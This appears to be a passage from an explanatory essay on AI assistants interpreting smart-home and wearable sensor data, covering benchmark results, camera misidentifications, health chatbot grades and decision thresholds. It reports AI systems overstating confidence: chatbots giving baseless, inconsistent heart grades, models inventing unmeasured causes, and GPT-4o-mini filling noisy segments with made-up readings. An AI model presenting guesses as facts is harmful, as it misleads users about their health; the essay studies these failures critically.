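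Including a few solved examples in the prompt helped most models. In a trial with 50 snapshots and 50 sequences, the examples raised the average F1 score to 80.8 on snapshots and 71.2 on sequences. The sequence score is still not far above what a model would get by labelling every sequence anomalous.

The team also tried shortening long logs by removing repetition, such as a temperature that stays the same for hours. In a trial with 50 sequences, this cut the text by more than half for every model and changed accuracy little for most. But a harness that did this in a real home could remove the regular reports that show a sensor is still sending data.

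The newest model in the test was a preview of Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, and later models may do considerably better. Zou and colleagues also report no results for conventional anomaly-detection software on the same cases, so their figures can't show whether a language model would work better in a home than a simpler program trained on that home's routines.

### Finding the cause

An alarm is much more useful if it names the right device. To measure this, Zou and colleagues compare the set of devices responsible for the anomaly, *D*ₐ, with the set the model names, *D*ₚ:

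location score = |*D*ₐ ∩ *D*ₚ| / |*D*ₐ ∪ *D*ₚ|

The score is the number of conflicting devices that the model names, divided by the number of different devices that are in conflict or named by the model. If the heater and the air conditioner conflict but the model names the heater and the curtains, the score is 1/3.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average on snapshots, 0.491, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest on sequences, 0.365. GPT-5 averaged 0.416 and 0.251. A missed anomaly scores zero under this formula, so the low averages probably reflect missed anomalies as well as wrong diagnoses. If the averages include every anomaly, GPT-5 scored about 0.60 on the anomalies it detected in snapshots and 0.51 on those it detected in sequences. Even at those scores, a family would often check the wrong device.

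The models also had to explain each anomaly. GPT-5-mini scored their explanations from 1 to 5 against ones written by people, and a score of 4 or more counted as valid. Gemini 3 Pro gave valid explanations for 74% of 100 sampled snapshots, and most models stayed below 70%. On 100 sequences, the best model averaged 3.19. A score of 3 means the explanation partly overlaps with the right one but misses the core cause or leaves it unclear.

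None of these scores directly measures whether a model can tell a broken sensor from a real hazard. *SmartBench* could be used to test this, because its anomalies include both real water leaks and false readings from leak sensors. But it counts a detection as correct if the model labels the case anomalous for any reason. A model could receive a false leak reading, report a flood and get full credit for detection. It might also get a good location score, since the leak sensor is a relevant device whether or not the leak is real.

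If a model confuses a sensor fault with a hazard, only its explanation would reveal the mistake, and the published explanation scores are averages over all kinds of anomaly. Those averages suggest that models would often make this mistake, especially in long event logs, but the actual rate could be higher or lower than the general error rate. A useful follow-up would pair each real leak with a faulty sensor that gives the same first reading, then vary the evidence from other devices.

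### When real anomalies are rare

Half of the cases in *SmartBench* are anomalous, but most moments in a real home are normal. This greatly reduces the share of alarms that are true. If *p* is the base rate (how often an anomaly occurs among all the situations checked), *R* is the recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

odds that an alarm is true = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *R* / *F*

Suppose GPT-5 checks 10,000 snapshots, of which 1 in 100 is anomalous. It reports about 69 of the 100 real anomalies and wrongly reports 5.5% of the 9,900 normal snapshots, or about 545. The family receives about 614 alarms, of which 11% are true.

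For sequences, GPT-5 detects 49 of the 100 anomalies and raises about 2,200 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms are true. The following table shows how this percentage depends on the base rate.

| Share of situations that are anomalous | GPT-5, snapshots | GPT-5, sequences | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in SmartBench | 93 | 69 | 54 |
| 1 in 10 | 58 | 20 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
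| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The ratio *R*/*F* measures how much an alarm raises the odds of an anomaly. It is 12.5 for GPT-5 on snapshots, so an alarm makes an anomaly much more likely, although still unlikely overall. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on sequences, the ratio is only 1.16. At a base rate of 1 in 100, its alarm raises the probability of an anomaly from 1% to 1.2%.

If an assistant checked a snapshot every hour, a base rate of 1 in 100 would mean an anomaly about every four days. That seems plausible if anomalies include a heater and an air conditioner running together, but it is far too high for fires and gas leaks. With hourly checks, GPT-5 would raise about 1.3 false alarms a day. These would probably cluster, because a harmless but unusual arrangement, such as a window left open beside a warm radiator, could trigger the same alarm every hour until somebody changed it.

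All of this relies on rates from *SmartBench*, which may not carry over to real homes. Guests, building work and missing readings could increase false alarms, but a developer could probably reduce false alarms by asking the model to report only dangers to life. *SmartBench* also gives a gas leak the same weight as a conflict between two appliances, so its overall rates may not apply to either one.

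The calculation still gives newer models a target. For half of the alarms to be true at a base rate of 1 in 100, a model with GPT-5's recall on snapshots would need a false positive rate of about 0.7%, one-eighth of GPT-5's. A high score on a balanced benchmark doesn't show that a model comes close to that rate.

### Gemini for Home's cameras

Google already sells a product that makes similar judgements about video. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, a recorded event that would once have been labelled "activity or animal detected" may now be described as "dog barking and digging in garden". Users can receive a shorter version as a notification, and a Home Brief sums up the day each evening.

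The help page gives no error rate, so the public evidence is mainly reviews and complaints. In late October 2025, Tom's Guide's *Google Home acting "pretty creepy" as users report fake identities* reported that a couple of Reddit users claimed their devices had started reporting made-up people and events. Android Authority's later article, *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons*, said that one Australian user's system repeatedly mistook cats for raccoons, which do not live in Australia, and kangaroos for people.

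SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* describes a better experience. Around Halloween, the reviewer got the notification "Person in grim reaper costume walks by." The reviewer also asked whether any packages had arrived and when somebody had last walked the dog. The answers were slow, but the reviewer called the error rate "mercifully low" without giving a figure.

These accounts can't establish how often the cameras are wrong, since people rarely post about correct identifications. But they show that a false report doesn't require a broken sensor. The camera may record a clear picture of a kangaroo, and the model may still describe it as a person at the back door. The older label, "animal detected", was less informative but left less room for error.

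Google has made several changes that should reduce unwanted or incorrect alerts:

- The system no longer writes descriptions for generic motion when it has not identified anything such as a person, animal, package or vehicle, according to 9to5Google's *Google Home AI Descriptions will now skip 'generic' motion-only events*. This means less clutter, but a hazard that the system can't classify, such as water spreading across a floor, might also get no description.
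- Cameras can now use body size and clothing colour to recognise people whose faces they can't see clearly, according to The Indian Express' *Google Nest cameras get smarter*. Google expects them to mistake fewer family members for strangers. The opposite error may become more likely, since a burglar could have the same build and a similar coat.
- Pet Memory lets users give the system their pets' names and types. Droid Life (2026) quotes Google's claim that this will "reduce misidentifications".
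- The newest wired cameras follow Activity Zones, the parts of the picture a user wants to monitor, more precisely, as Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, reports.

At least one of these changes, Pet Memory, did poorly in an independent test. It failed to reliably tell a Verge reviewer's cats apart, according to a summary in AInauten's *Google's Pet Memory forgot who my cats are*. There are no before-and-after error rates to show how much the other changes help.

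The system can also describe sounds, including breaking glass, screaming and alarm sirens, but Google says it captures and describes sound only after motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle has triggered a recording. The feature would therefore miss a smoke alarm going off in a still, empty room, even if the microphone and the model were both working.

Errors in camera descriptions matter more now that they can cause actions. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that users can describe an event in ordinary language and have the cameras start a routine when they see it. If the routine turns on the porch light when a person approaches, a mistake involving a kangaroo would do little harm. A routine that unlocks the door when the user's child comes home would be much riskier, because the camera might mistake another child for theirs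 and unlock the door before anyone could read the description and notice the error.

### How false alarms make people miss true ones

At GPT-5's rates on sequences and a base rate of 1 in 100, a family would receive about 45 false alarms for every true one. If each took two minutes to check, the family would spend an hour and a half on false alarms for each real anomaly they found. Most people would stop checking long before that, which would be fairly sensible. Each ignored alarm that turns out to be false also makes the next one easier to ignore.

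A family's protection depends on both the model and how the family responds to its alarms. If the model reports a share *R* of real anomalies (its recall) and the family checks a random share *c* of its alarms, they will find *R* × *c* of the anomalies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 91% on sequences, but if its constant alarms led a family to check only one in four, they would catch 23% of real anomalies. GPT-5 had a recall of 49%, so a family that checked every alarm would catch more than twice as many.

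These response rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the household and the kind of alarm. People would probably check a report of gas more often than one about an open curtain. The problem is real, though, and Hnat and colleagues came to ignore their own failure emails.

Accurate notifications can have the same effect if there are too many of them. In The Verge's *Google's Pet Memory forgot who my cats are*, the reviewer uses security cameras to look after pets but often misses important notifications because of the "barrage" of others.

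An evening summary such as Google's Home Brief can replace some notifications. It works well for events that can wait, such as a delivery or the dog digging in the garden. But the system still has to decide correctly which events are urgent, because a resident needs to know about a pipe that bursts in the morning well before the evening.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

An assistant that recognises a hazard may still carry on with its original task. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families in 30 simulated kitchens. Each model controlled a household robot doing a chore, such as washing a butter knife, in a kitchen with a hazard, such as a phone in the sink. The robot was supposed to deal with the hazard before continuing.

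The team tested each model in two separate roles. As a judge, it had to detect and identify any hazard in the scene. As the robot's planner, it had to choose the next action. In both roles it received an image, and in half of the tests it also received an accurate text description of the visible objects and their states.

The researchers told the planner which correct actions the robot had already taken, so earlier mistakes could not prevent it from reaching the hazard. They regard this as a best case. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, on only 100 examples because of the cost, so each row below is based on few cases. The figures are percentages.

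| Hazard | Recognised from image | Dealt with from image | Recognised with text added | Dealt with when text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100 | 29.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Appliance misuse | 28.6 | 14.3 | 100 | 92.9 |
| Food spoilage | 50.0 | 100 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Property damage | 21.4 | 7.1 | 85.7 | 35.7 |
| Unsanitary conditions | 85.7 | 35.7 | 92.9 | 28.6 |
| Falls and trips | 29.4 | 11.8 | 76.5 | 11.8 |
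| Average | 52.5 | 33.1 | 92.5 | 60.1 |

With the text description, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the hazards but dealt with only 60.1%. The gap was larger for some open models, such as Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, which recognised 60.8% and dealt with 12.3%. *STALE* reports a similar gap between recognising an outdated fact and using that knowledge.

The right action also doesn't prove that the model understood the danger. From images alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised half of the food-spoilage hazards but dealt with all of them, perhaps because the corrective step was also a normal part of the task.

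In *SafetyALFRED*, the images showed the kitchen as it was and the text gave the true state of each object, so the failures came from how the models interpreted and acted on accurate information. The text nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of successful action, which suggests that reliable device states can help an assistant a great deal. A false state, such as "off" for a burner that is on, could presumably mislead it, but the paper does not test this.

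Most of the results apply more directly to robots than to smart homes, because a home assistant can't pick up a phone or clear an obstacle from the floor. It can warn somebody or switch off an appliance that allows remote control. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on fire hazards and misused appliances when it had accurate text, so an assistant with a correct reading from the stove might handle these cases fairly well. With only a camera, the same model recognised every fire hazard but acted on fewer than a third.

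Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also tried using one agent to look for hazards and another to deal with them. This improved the results only slightly, so a developer can't assume that a planner will respond to what a separate hazard detector finds.

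## What happens when a wearable's estimate is read as a medical fact?

A watch's report of poor fitness is much harder to check than a smoke detector's reading, which someone can verify by walking into the kitchen. The wearer can't see how the watch calculated the figure and may not feel whether it is right. If a chatbot receives the figure without a margin of error, it may treat a rough estimate as fact in its advice.

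### How a watch gets its numbers

Most watches and fitness bands measure the pulse with light, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). A small lamp shines into the skin, and a sensor records how much light comes back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the wrist, which absorbs a little more light, so the signal rises and falls with the pulse. Software finds the peaks and calculates

heart rate = 60 / *t*

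where *t* is the average time between peaks in seconds. Peaks 0.8 seconds apart give a rate of 75 beats a minute.

Movement shifts the sensor against the skin, and a loose strap lets in outside light. Both can produce a signal that looks like a pulse. Software usually filters out changes that are too fast or too slow to be heartbeats, but this only partly solves the problem. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap wristband for low- and middle-income countries whose filter keeps changes between 0.5 and 2.5 cycles per second, or 30 to 150 a minute. Walking at 110 steps a minute jolts the sensor at a rate within that range, so the software could mistake steps for heartbeats. The filter would also weaken the signal from a heart beating 180 times a minute.

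The same team tested a widely used open-source program on PPG recordings from 22 healthy people, reduced to the wristband's low sampling rate. The program's quality checks rejected about 30% of the four-second segments. On the segments it accepted, its heart rate estimates were off by an average of 22.5 beats a minute. A commercial watch should do far better with longer recordings and its maker's own software, but the result shows that a reading can pass a quality check and still be badly wrong.

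Other figures are further removed from what the sensor detects. VO2 max is the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask, so a watch's software estimates it from other data. Apple says it has validated its fitness estimates, but independent researchers found that they run low by an average of 13%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. With that error, a person whose true value was 45 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per minute would see about 39. The error for any one wearer may be larger or smaller than the average.

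Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, depends on the exact timing of each peak, so one false peak can distort it. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models*, point out that measurements also depend on where a device sits and on the shape of the wearer's body. They note that calculated values such as VO2 max are easier to interpret than raw signals but inevitably simplify them. A chatbot that receives only the calculated value can't recover the lost detail.

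### A reporter's heart gets an F

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, connected his Apple Health data to ChatGPT Health. The data included 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements from ten years of wearing an Apple Watch. When Fowler asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, ChatGPT gave him an F.

When Fowler questioned the result, ChatGPT apologised and called the grade a blunt readout from "device-only data". It suggested connecting his medical records for a more useful score, and when he did, the grade rose to a D. Claude, which had just gained a similar feature, gave him a C.

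Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F. He thought Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who has written about the potential of AI in medicine, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless".

Uncertain input explains part of the error. ChatGPT had access to Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it based much of its verdict on the VO2 max estimate and also emphasised heart-rate variability. Claude graded his VO2 max a D+ without being critical enough of the estimate. *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports Topol's observation that both measures can vary widely with device, calibration and context, and that doctors rarely use either alone to assess a heart.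 More data did not solve the problem, because ChatGPT already had the better evidence when it gave the D.

Changes of watch may have added a separate error. Fowler's resting heart rate swung sharply whenever he got a new one, which suggests that the watches measured it differently. If *b*₁ is the bias of the old watch and *b*₂ the bias of the new one, then

change in the readings = change in the body + (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

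If the old watch read two beats too low and the new one reads three too high, the wearer's resting heart rate appears to rise by five beats when they switch. ChatGPT had earlier advised Fowler to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. The column does not establish that a new watch caused that increase, but anyone interpreting it should have considered the possibility. Wearing both watches for a week would give a rough estimate of *b*₂ − *b*₁. Software updates can also cause similar jumps, and Apple says it keeps improving its heart-rate measurements.

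Replacing a device can also leave a chatbot with outdated data. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Now Rolling Out to U.S. Users* (2026) includes a later item reporting that Withings, which makes smart scales, requires customers who create an account on or after 13 October 2026 to pay for automatic syncing with Apple Health. A person who bought a Withings scale and declined to pay might therefore have only weights from their previous scale in Apple Health, and a chatbot could treat the most recent of these as current.

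The models were also inconsistent. When Fowler repeated his question, ChatGPT's grade varied between F and B, while Claude's varied between C and B-. Some of ChatGPT's variation may have come from differences in the information it used. Across conversations, it failed to retain his age, gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left his blood tests out of the analysis. There is also no standard definition of a B in heart health, so each grade depended partly on the model's own scale.

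A user can detect inconsistency by asking the same question several times, but this does not reveal the other two errors. A chatbot that gave Fowler a D every time would look reliable even if it based every grade on the same doubtful VO2 max estimate.

OpenAI said it could not reproduce the large swings and that ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. It said it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbots' answers naturally vary, and that Claude had no separate version tuned for health and could give only general context. Both companies said their products do not replace doctors or provide diagnoses. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the same warning at the January launch. Fowler argued that if the chatbots couldn't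 grade a heart accurately, they should have declined, as both did when he asked at what age he might die.

He did find ChatGPT useful for plotting his data and for narrow questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. These uses are safer because the answer describes the recorded data and a user can check it against the chart, although switching watches could still distort a comparison across years.

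The test involved one man whose doctor considered him healthy, so it could reveal false alarms but could hardly show whether the chatbots would reassure someone with a failing heart.

### A better experience with medical records

MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* pairs Fowler's test with an account from Amy Gleason, an adviser at the US agency that runs Medicare. Her daughter Morgan, 27, has a rare autoimmune disease. A clinical trial had rejected Morgan because her records also listed ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease.

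Morgan uploaded her records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find another trial. It found the same one and suggested that she might be eligible after all, because her records pointed to a milder form of colitis that the trial did not exclude. It also found an old note on a tonsil biopsy that recommended checking for autoimmune disease. According to Gleason, nobody had noticed the note during the 15 months it took to get a diagnosis.

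MedCity News does not report whether a doctor confirmed the milder diagnosis or whether the trial accepted Morgan. Even so, her case and Fowler's are compatible, because a chatbot may be good at searching a large collection of documents, as Morgan's question required, but poor at judging a heart from estimates whose errors were not visible in the data, as Fowler's required. A doctor can also check Morgan's answer against the biopsy note. At the same event, Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, cited Fowler's experience as a warning and predicted that the best tools for patients would be more tailored to each patient than a general chatbot. Gleason also said people should use these models with a doctor for now.

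Fowler tested an early version. OpenAI said that the feature it opened to US adults in July 2026 built on feedback from early testers. The free version used GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol (Shah, 2026, *ChatGPT Health integration brings Apple Health data to AI chats*). ChatGPT can now ask users to review their conditions, medications and family history (Engadget, *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*), and users can correct information that is incomplete or out of date (MacRumors).

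Users can easily correct a record that still lists a medication they stopped taking last year, but few could correct a VO2 max estimate, because they don't know the true value. None of these reports includes a repeat of Fowler's test, so it remains unclear whether the new models give more consistent grades or put less weight on doubtful estimates.

### Explanations that go beyond the data

People also ask chatbots why a figure changed, for example why they slept badly on Tuesday. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 14,922 answers to such questions for "epistemic overreach", where an explanation implies more than the data can support.

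The data came from three long-running studies of American college students, in which phones and other devices recorded activity, sleep and phone use, and the students reported their moods. The team picked 829 cases in which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. If the values followed a bell curve, about one day in six would qualify, so many of these days may have needed no special explanation.

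Three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) explained each case with three amounts of data. They did so once with an open prompt that asked what may have caused the change, and once with a prompt that told them to stay within the evidence, mention missing data and express uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each explanation against 16 yes-or-no questions:

| Kind of overreach | Questions | Example of what the judge looked for |
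|---|---|---|
| Cause | 3 | A cause that the data does not support |
| Missing context | 3 | Missing data treated as a sign that all was normal |
| Confidence | 3 | A guess presented as established |
| Timing | 4 | A later event blamed for an earlier change |
| Diagnosis | 3 | A mental state or illness inferred without support |

Each explanation's score is the share of the 16 problems it contained. With the open prompt, scores averaged 0.168, 0.139 and 0.142 in the three datasets, or between two and three problems per explanation. The paper does not give the share of explanations with at least one problem, which could be much higher than these averages.

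The average also combines very different rates for different kinds of overreach. Timing errors were almost absent and missing-context problems were rare, but explanations contained 30% to 39% of the possible problems with causes. The models usually described the change correctly but attributed it to something nobody had measured, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

The stricter prompt cut the average scores by 37% to 42%, to between 0.083 and 0.098. GPT-5-nano's scores fell by about 60% in every dataset, while Qwen's fell by only 6% to 18%. Hedging did not necessarily fix the problem, because saying that a quiet day "may suggest stress" still raises the idea of stress without evidence.

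Giving the models more data helped in two of the datasets but not in StudentLife, where the open-prompt score stayed at about 0.17 however much they received. The fullest version of StudentLife included students' classes and deadlines. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that such details help a model build a convincing story without showing what caused the change. An assignment due on Wednesday makes stress a plausible reason for a bad Tuesday night, but the cause could also be something missing from the data, such as a noisy neighbour.

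The scoring has weaknesses. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach, but the paper does not report how well Claude agreed with them. The models were also much smaller than those behind ChatGPT's paid plans, and no students saw the explanations. The audit is good evidence that small models readily invent causes for changes in personal data, but it can't show how often current health chatbots do so or whether users believe them.

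### An agent that checks its evidence

*VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes a more careful approach by not giving the language model the raw signals. It gives the model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a set of 29 tools, many of which calculate values such as heart rate from PPG or from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model chooses the tools and writes the answer from their results.

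Before it answers, the system makes four checks:

- Every planned step returned a result.
- Every tool ran successfully.
- Each result contains the required fields.
- Results from different tools do not conflict, for example by giving different heart rates.

If a check fails, the model gets a description of the problem and writes a new plan. Its instructions are to acknowledge the gap if the data really is unavailable.

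To test the checks, the team replaced some important tool results with failures while the system answered 240 questions about short recordings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Chance that a key result is replaced | Full system | Without the checks | Without a second plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| 15% | 78 | 75 | 78 |
| 30% | 78 | 71 | 73 |
| 50% | 70 | 65 | 67 |

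The full system lost one percentage point when 30% of the results failed, while the version without checks lost nine. The gain is useful, but the seven-point difference between them is only about 17 questions.

Each artificial failure was explicitly labelled as a failure, so the experiment tested only the kind that is easier to detect. The paper states that the raw signals stayed unchanged and that the experiment "does not test robustness to noisy or missing signal segments". If a loose strap made a tool return 110 beats a minute when the true rate was 70, the result would pass the first three checks. The consistency check might catch it, but two tools analysing the same corrupted signal could easily agree.

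Another comparison in the paper suggests how much accurate inputs matter. Health-LLM, an older method that gives a language model a written summary of the data, answered 50% of the questions about short recordings correctly when software calculated the values from the signals. When given the correct values from the datasets, it answered 78% correctly. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since a few questions asked for one of those values. *VitalAgent* scored 86% on these questions but only 56% on questions about longer periods. In three-quarters of its wrong answers, the tools had run successfully, so a check for failed tools would not have caught these errors.

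### Alerts about an irregular heartbeat

Zhu, Jia and colleagues also tested whether the system could warn users about atrial fibrillation without being asked. This irregular heart rhythm often comes and goes, and many people learn they have it only after a serious event. The test used 90.2 hours of recordings from 69 people, with 47 labelled episodes.

The team compared a simple rule based on heartbeat timing with ECGFounder, a specialised model trained on ECGs. They also combined the two, and then added a language model that could make an alert more urgent but could not cancel one. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. A false alert is one issued while the reference labels showed no atrial fibrillation.

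| Method | Episodes with a new alert, of 47 | False alerts | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat-timing rule | 24 | 337 | 4.1 |
| ECGFounder | 12 | 17 | 0.2 |
| Both | 12 | 278 | 3.4 |
| Both, with language model | 15 | 317 | 3.9 |

The language model added alerts for three episodes and 39 false alerts. The paper concludes that the model gave no clear net benefit. At nearly four false alerts an hour, a person who wore the device for 24 hours would receive about 93, so most people would switch the alerts off.

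ECGFounder's 12 alerts understate how well it performed, because the system does not repeat an alert while an earlier one is still open. This explains 21 of the 35 episodes without a new alert. In the other 14, the system did not find the three consecutive ten-second windows of strong evidence it required. Not repeating alerts is sensible if the first one was right, but if it was false, the system could fail to announce a real episode that began before the false alert closed. The paper does not report how often this happened.

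The system also has a useful safeguard for missing data. It closes an alert only after 20 seconds of valid readings without atrial fibrillation, so it does not treat a missing signal as evidence that the heart has returned to normal. But the alert test used ECG signals from existing research recordings, not the optical signals that most watches use for continuous monitoring. Performance on a loose watch during a run could be much worse.

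### When a language model fills the gaps

Guardian Angel, a wristband from Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, has no screen, and its parts cost $12.72. Every four-second burst of raw sensor data goes to GPT-4o-mini, which estimates heart rate, blood oxygen and activity. The wristband sends the results through WhatsApp.

The team defends this design on practical grounds. Cheap sensors produce noisy signals, and conventional software discards the worst of them, leaving gaps in the record that can make users lose trust in the device. A language model can use the pulse signal and movement data together and may find a plausible value where conventional software finds none. For someone who can't afford a better device or easily see a doctor, a continuous, understandable record may be more useful than an accurate one full of gaps.

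Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues tested this on 1,003 segments from the same recordings of healthy people.

| | Conventional program | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with a heart rate and oxygen value | 70.3% | 100% |
| Average heart-rate error, beats a minute | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| Average blood-oxygen error, percentage points | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Activity correctly identified | 32.8% | 38.5% |

The model had a lower average error than the conventional program, even though it also estimated heart rate for the 298 segments that the program rejected. But the paper does not report the model's error on those segments separately, and they are the gaps it was supposed to fill. If the model was equally accurate on all segments, its estimates in the gaps were off by about 12 beats a minute on average. In the extreme case that it made no errors elsewhere, the average error in the gaps would be about 40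 beats a minute.

The results also leave doubt about whether the model was using the signals. It classified activity as sitting, walking or running with 38.5% accuracy, while random guessing would be right about a third of the time. This is weak evidence that it uses movement data to correct the pulse. The blood-oxygen result is also hard to interpret, because healthy people's values usually stay within a few points of 97%, so a program that always output 97% might also do well. Such a program would be dangerous for a person whose oxygen was falling, because it would keep reporting a normal value. Comparing the model with fixed guesses and testing it on people with low oxygen would help settle whether it has the same problem.

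The model gave a number for every segment, even though the prompt allowed it to return "N/A" for invalid data. Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues call this 100% availability and distinguish it from accuracy. A user who sees a heart rate of 78 cannot tell whether it was inferred from noise or based on a clean signal. The system silently ingests the value, even if another model made it up, and includes it in health summaries. It also stores any event it classes as urgent in its long-term memory, so a later answer could mention an episode that never happened.

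Twenty university students used the wristband for four days each. Their average trust in AI rose from 3.25 to 3.80 on a five-point scale, and they reported paying more attention to their heart rate. One student was shocked by a high heart rate reading and concluded that their own judgment was poor. The reading may have been correct, but the study measured attitudes and use, not the accuracy of the readings. Constant readings shown with no sign of uncertainty could make users less willing to trust how they feel when a reading is wrong.

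Guardian Angel's makers describe it as a wellness aid whose values are "not clinical-grade" and say nobody should use it for diagnosis. The harness could mark each doubtful value as an estimate from a poor signal, which would keep the record continuous without hiding the gaps. The chatbot could then leave those values out when it warns users about their health or tells them all is well.

### False alarms and false reassurance

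The F grade worried Fowler enough that he went for a run and then saw his doctor. The doctor told him he was fine and ordered another blood test, which included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that neither chatbot had suggested checking. MedCity News questions whether the test was necessary or only meant to reassure him. False alarms can cause anxiety, take up doctors' time and lead to tests that find nothing. Someone usually discovers the mistake, because the user seeks help.

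A person with chest pain who is falsely reassured that their heart data looks good may stay at home, where no doctor can correct the chatbot. This can do much more harm than a false alarm, and the harm can be harder to reverse. Engadget reports that a pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical recommendations led him not to seek treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in an artery of the lungs. The article does not mention wearable data, but a reassuring misreading of a watch could cause the same kind of harm.

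After seeing Fowler's results, Topol warned that inconsistent grades could frighten healthy people and give unhealthy people "a false sense that everything they're doing is great". The second group is less likely to appear in public evidence, because an ill person given a B may not learn of the mistake for years, if ever, while a healthy reporter given an F can write about it immediately. The shortage of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that false reassurance is rare.

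A missed heart problem can do more harm than an unnecessary appointment, which is a reason to issue more warnings, but doing so can also produce many more false alerts. *VitalAgent* reports that, compared with ECGFounder, the heartbeat-timing rule produced new alerts for 12 more episodes but also 320 more false alerts, or about 27 for each extra episode. That rate might be acceptable if the wearer only had to sit still for another reading after each alert, but it would be far too high if each alert included an instruction to call a doctor.

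A chatbot can also falsely reassure a user with a true statement. If a watch recorded only three of the past seven nights, "I found no irregular rhythm" could be true of the recordings but misleading about the week. Saying "I have data for three nights and can't assess the other four" gives the user a better reason to measure again. Even a full week of normal readings is not a reason for someone with chest pain to stay at home, because an optical pulse sensor cannot rule out a heart attack.

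## When should the assistant act, measure again or ask?

An assistant can never be certain that a reading is right, and it would be useless if it waited for certainty. It needs to be surer when a mistake could do more harm. Turning on a hall light because of a wrong reading does almost no harm, but turning off the heating in January while a frail person is asleep could put that person in hospital.

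### A rule for acting on a doubtful reading

Suppose a hub reports that a house is empty, and the assistant is considering turning off the heating. Let *p* be the probability that the reading is wrong. If the reading is right, waiting wastes some fuel, at a cost *W*. If it is wrong, acting leaves somebody in the cold, at a cost *H*. On average, acting costs *pH* and waiting costs (1 − *p*)*W*, so acting is better when

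*pH* < (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as *p* < *W* / (*W* + *H*)

With the invented figures *W* = 2 and *H* = 100, the threshold is 2/102, or 1.96%, so the assistant should turn off the heating only if it is more than 98% sure that nobody is home. The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *W*. A rough figure for *H* is still useful, even though nobody can measure exactly how bad a cold bedroom is. The threshold would be 3.8% if *H* were 50 and 1% if it were 200.

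Other decisions have very different thresholds. The threshold is 50% for the hall light, where both mistakes are about equally trivial. For a smoke reading, the action is to wake the family, and *W* measures how bad it is not to wake them when there is a fire. With *W* = 1,000 and *H* = 1, the threshold is 99.9%, so the assistant should wake them even if the reading is probably false. *H* rises if false alarms become so common that the family ignores them. A developer who sets one confidence level for every tool will make the assistant act too readily on the heating, not readily enough on the smoke alarm, or both.

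### How quickly a reading goes out of date

A correct reading becomes less reliable as people come and go. Suppose the house switches between empty and occupied at a rate *r* in either direction, and let *q* be the probability that its state now differs from its state when the sensor took the reading. Then *q* grows at the rate *r*(1 − *q*) − *rq*, because a second change can cancel the first. Starting from zero, this gives

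*q* = (1 − e^(−2*rt*)) / 2

after *t* hours. If *r* is 0.5 per hour, or one change every two hours on average, the probability is 1.6% after 2 minutes and 24% after 40. It eventually approaches 50%, at which point the reading says nothing about whether anyone is home.

With a perfect sensor, the assistant could act on the reading for 2.4 minutes before *q* passed the 1.96% threshold. At night, when *r* might be 0.05, it could do so for 24 minutes. This expiry time works like those that Shraga and colleagues gave to approvals, but it is calculated from a probability instead of a distance to a limit. A constant rate poorly describes a family that leaves at eight every morning, but the harness could estimate a separate rate for each hour from the hub's own records.

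Sensors also make mistakes. Suppose this one is wrong 2% of the time, whether the house is empty or occupied. After two minutes, the reading is wrong if the sensor erred and nothing changed, or if the sensor was right and something did:

*p* = 0.02 × 0.984 + 0.98 × 0.016 = 3.6%

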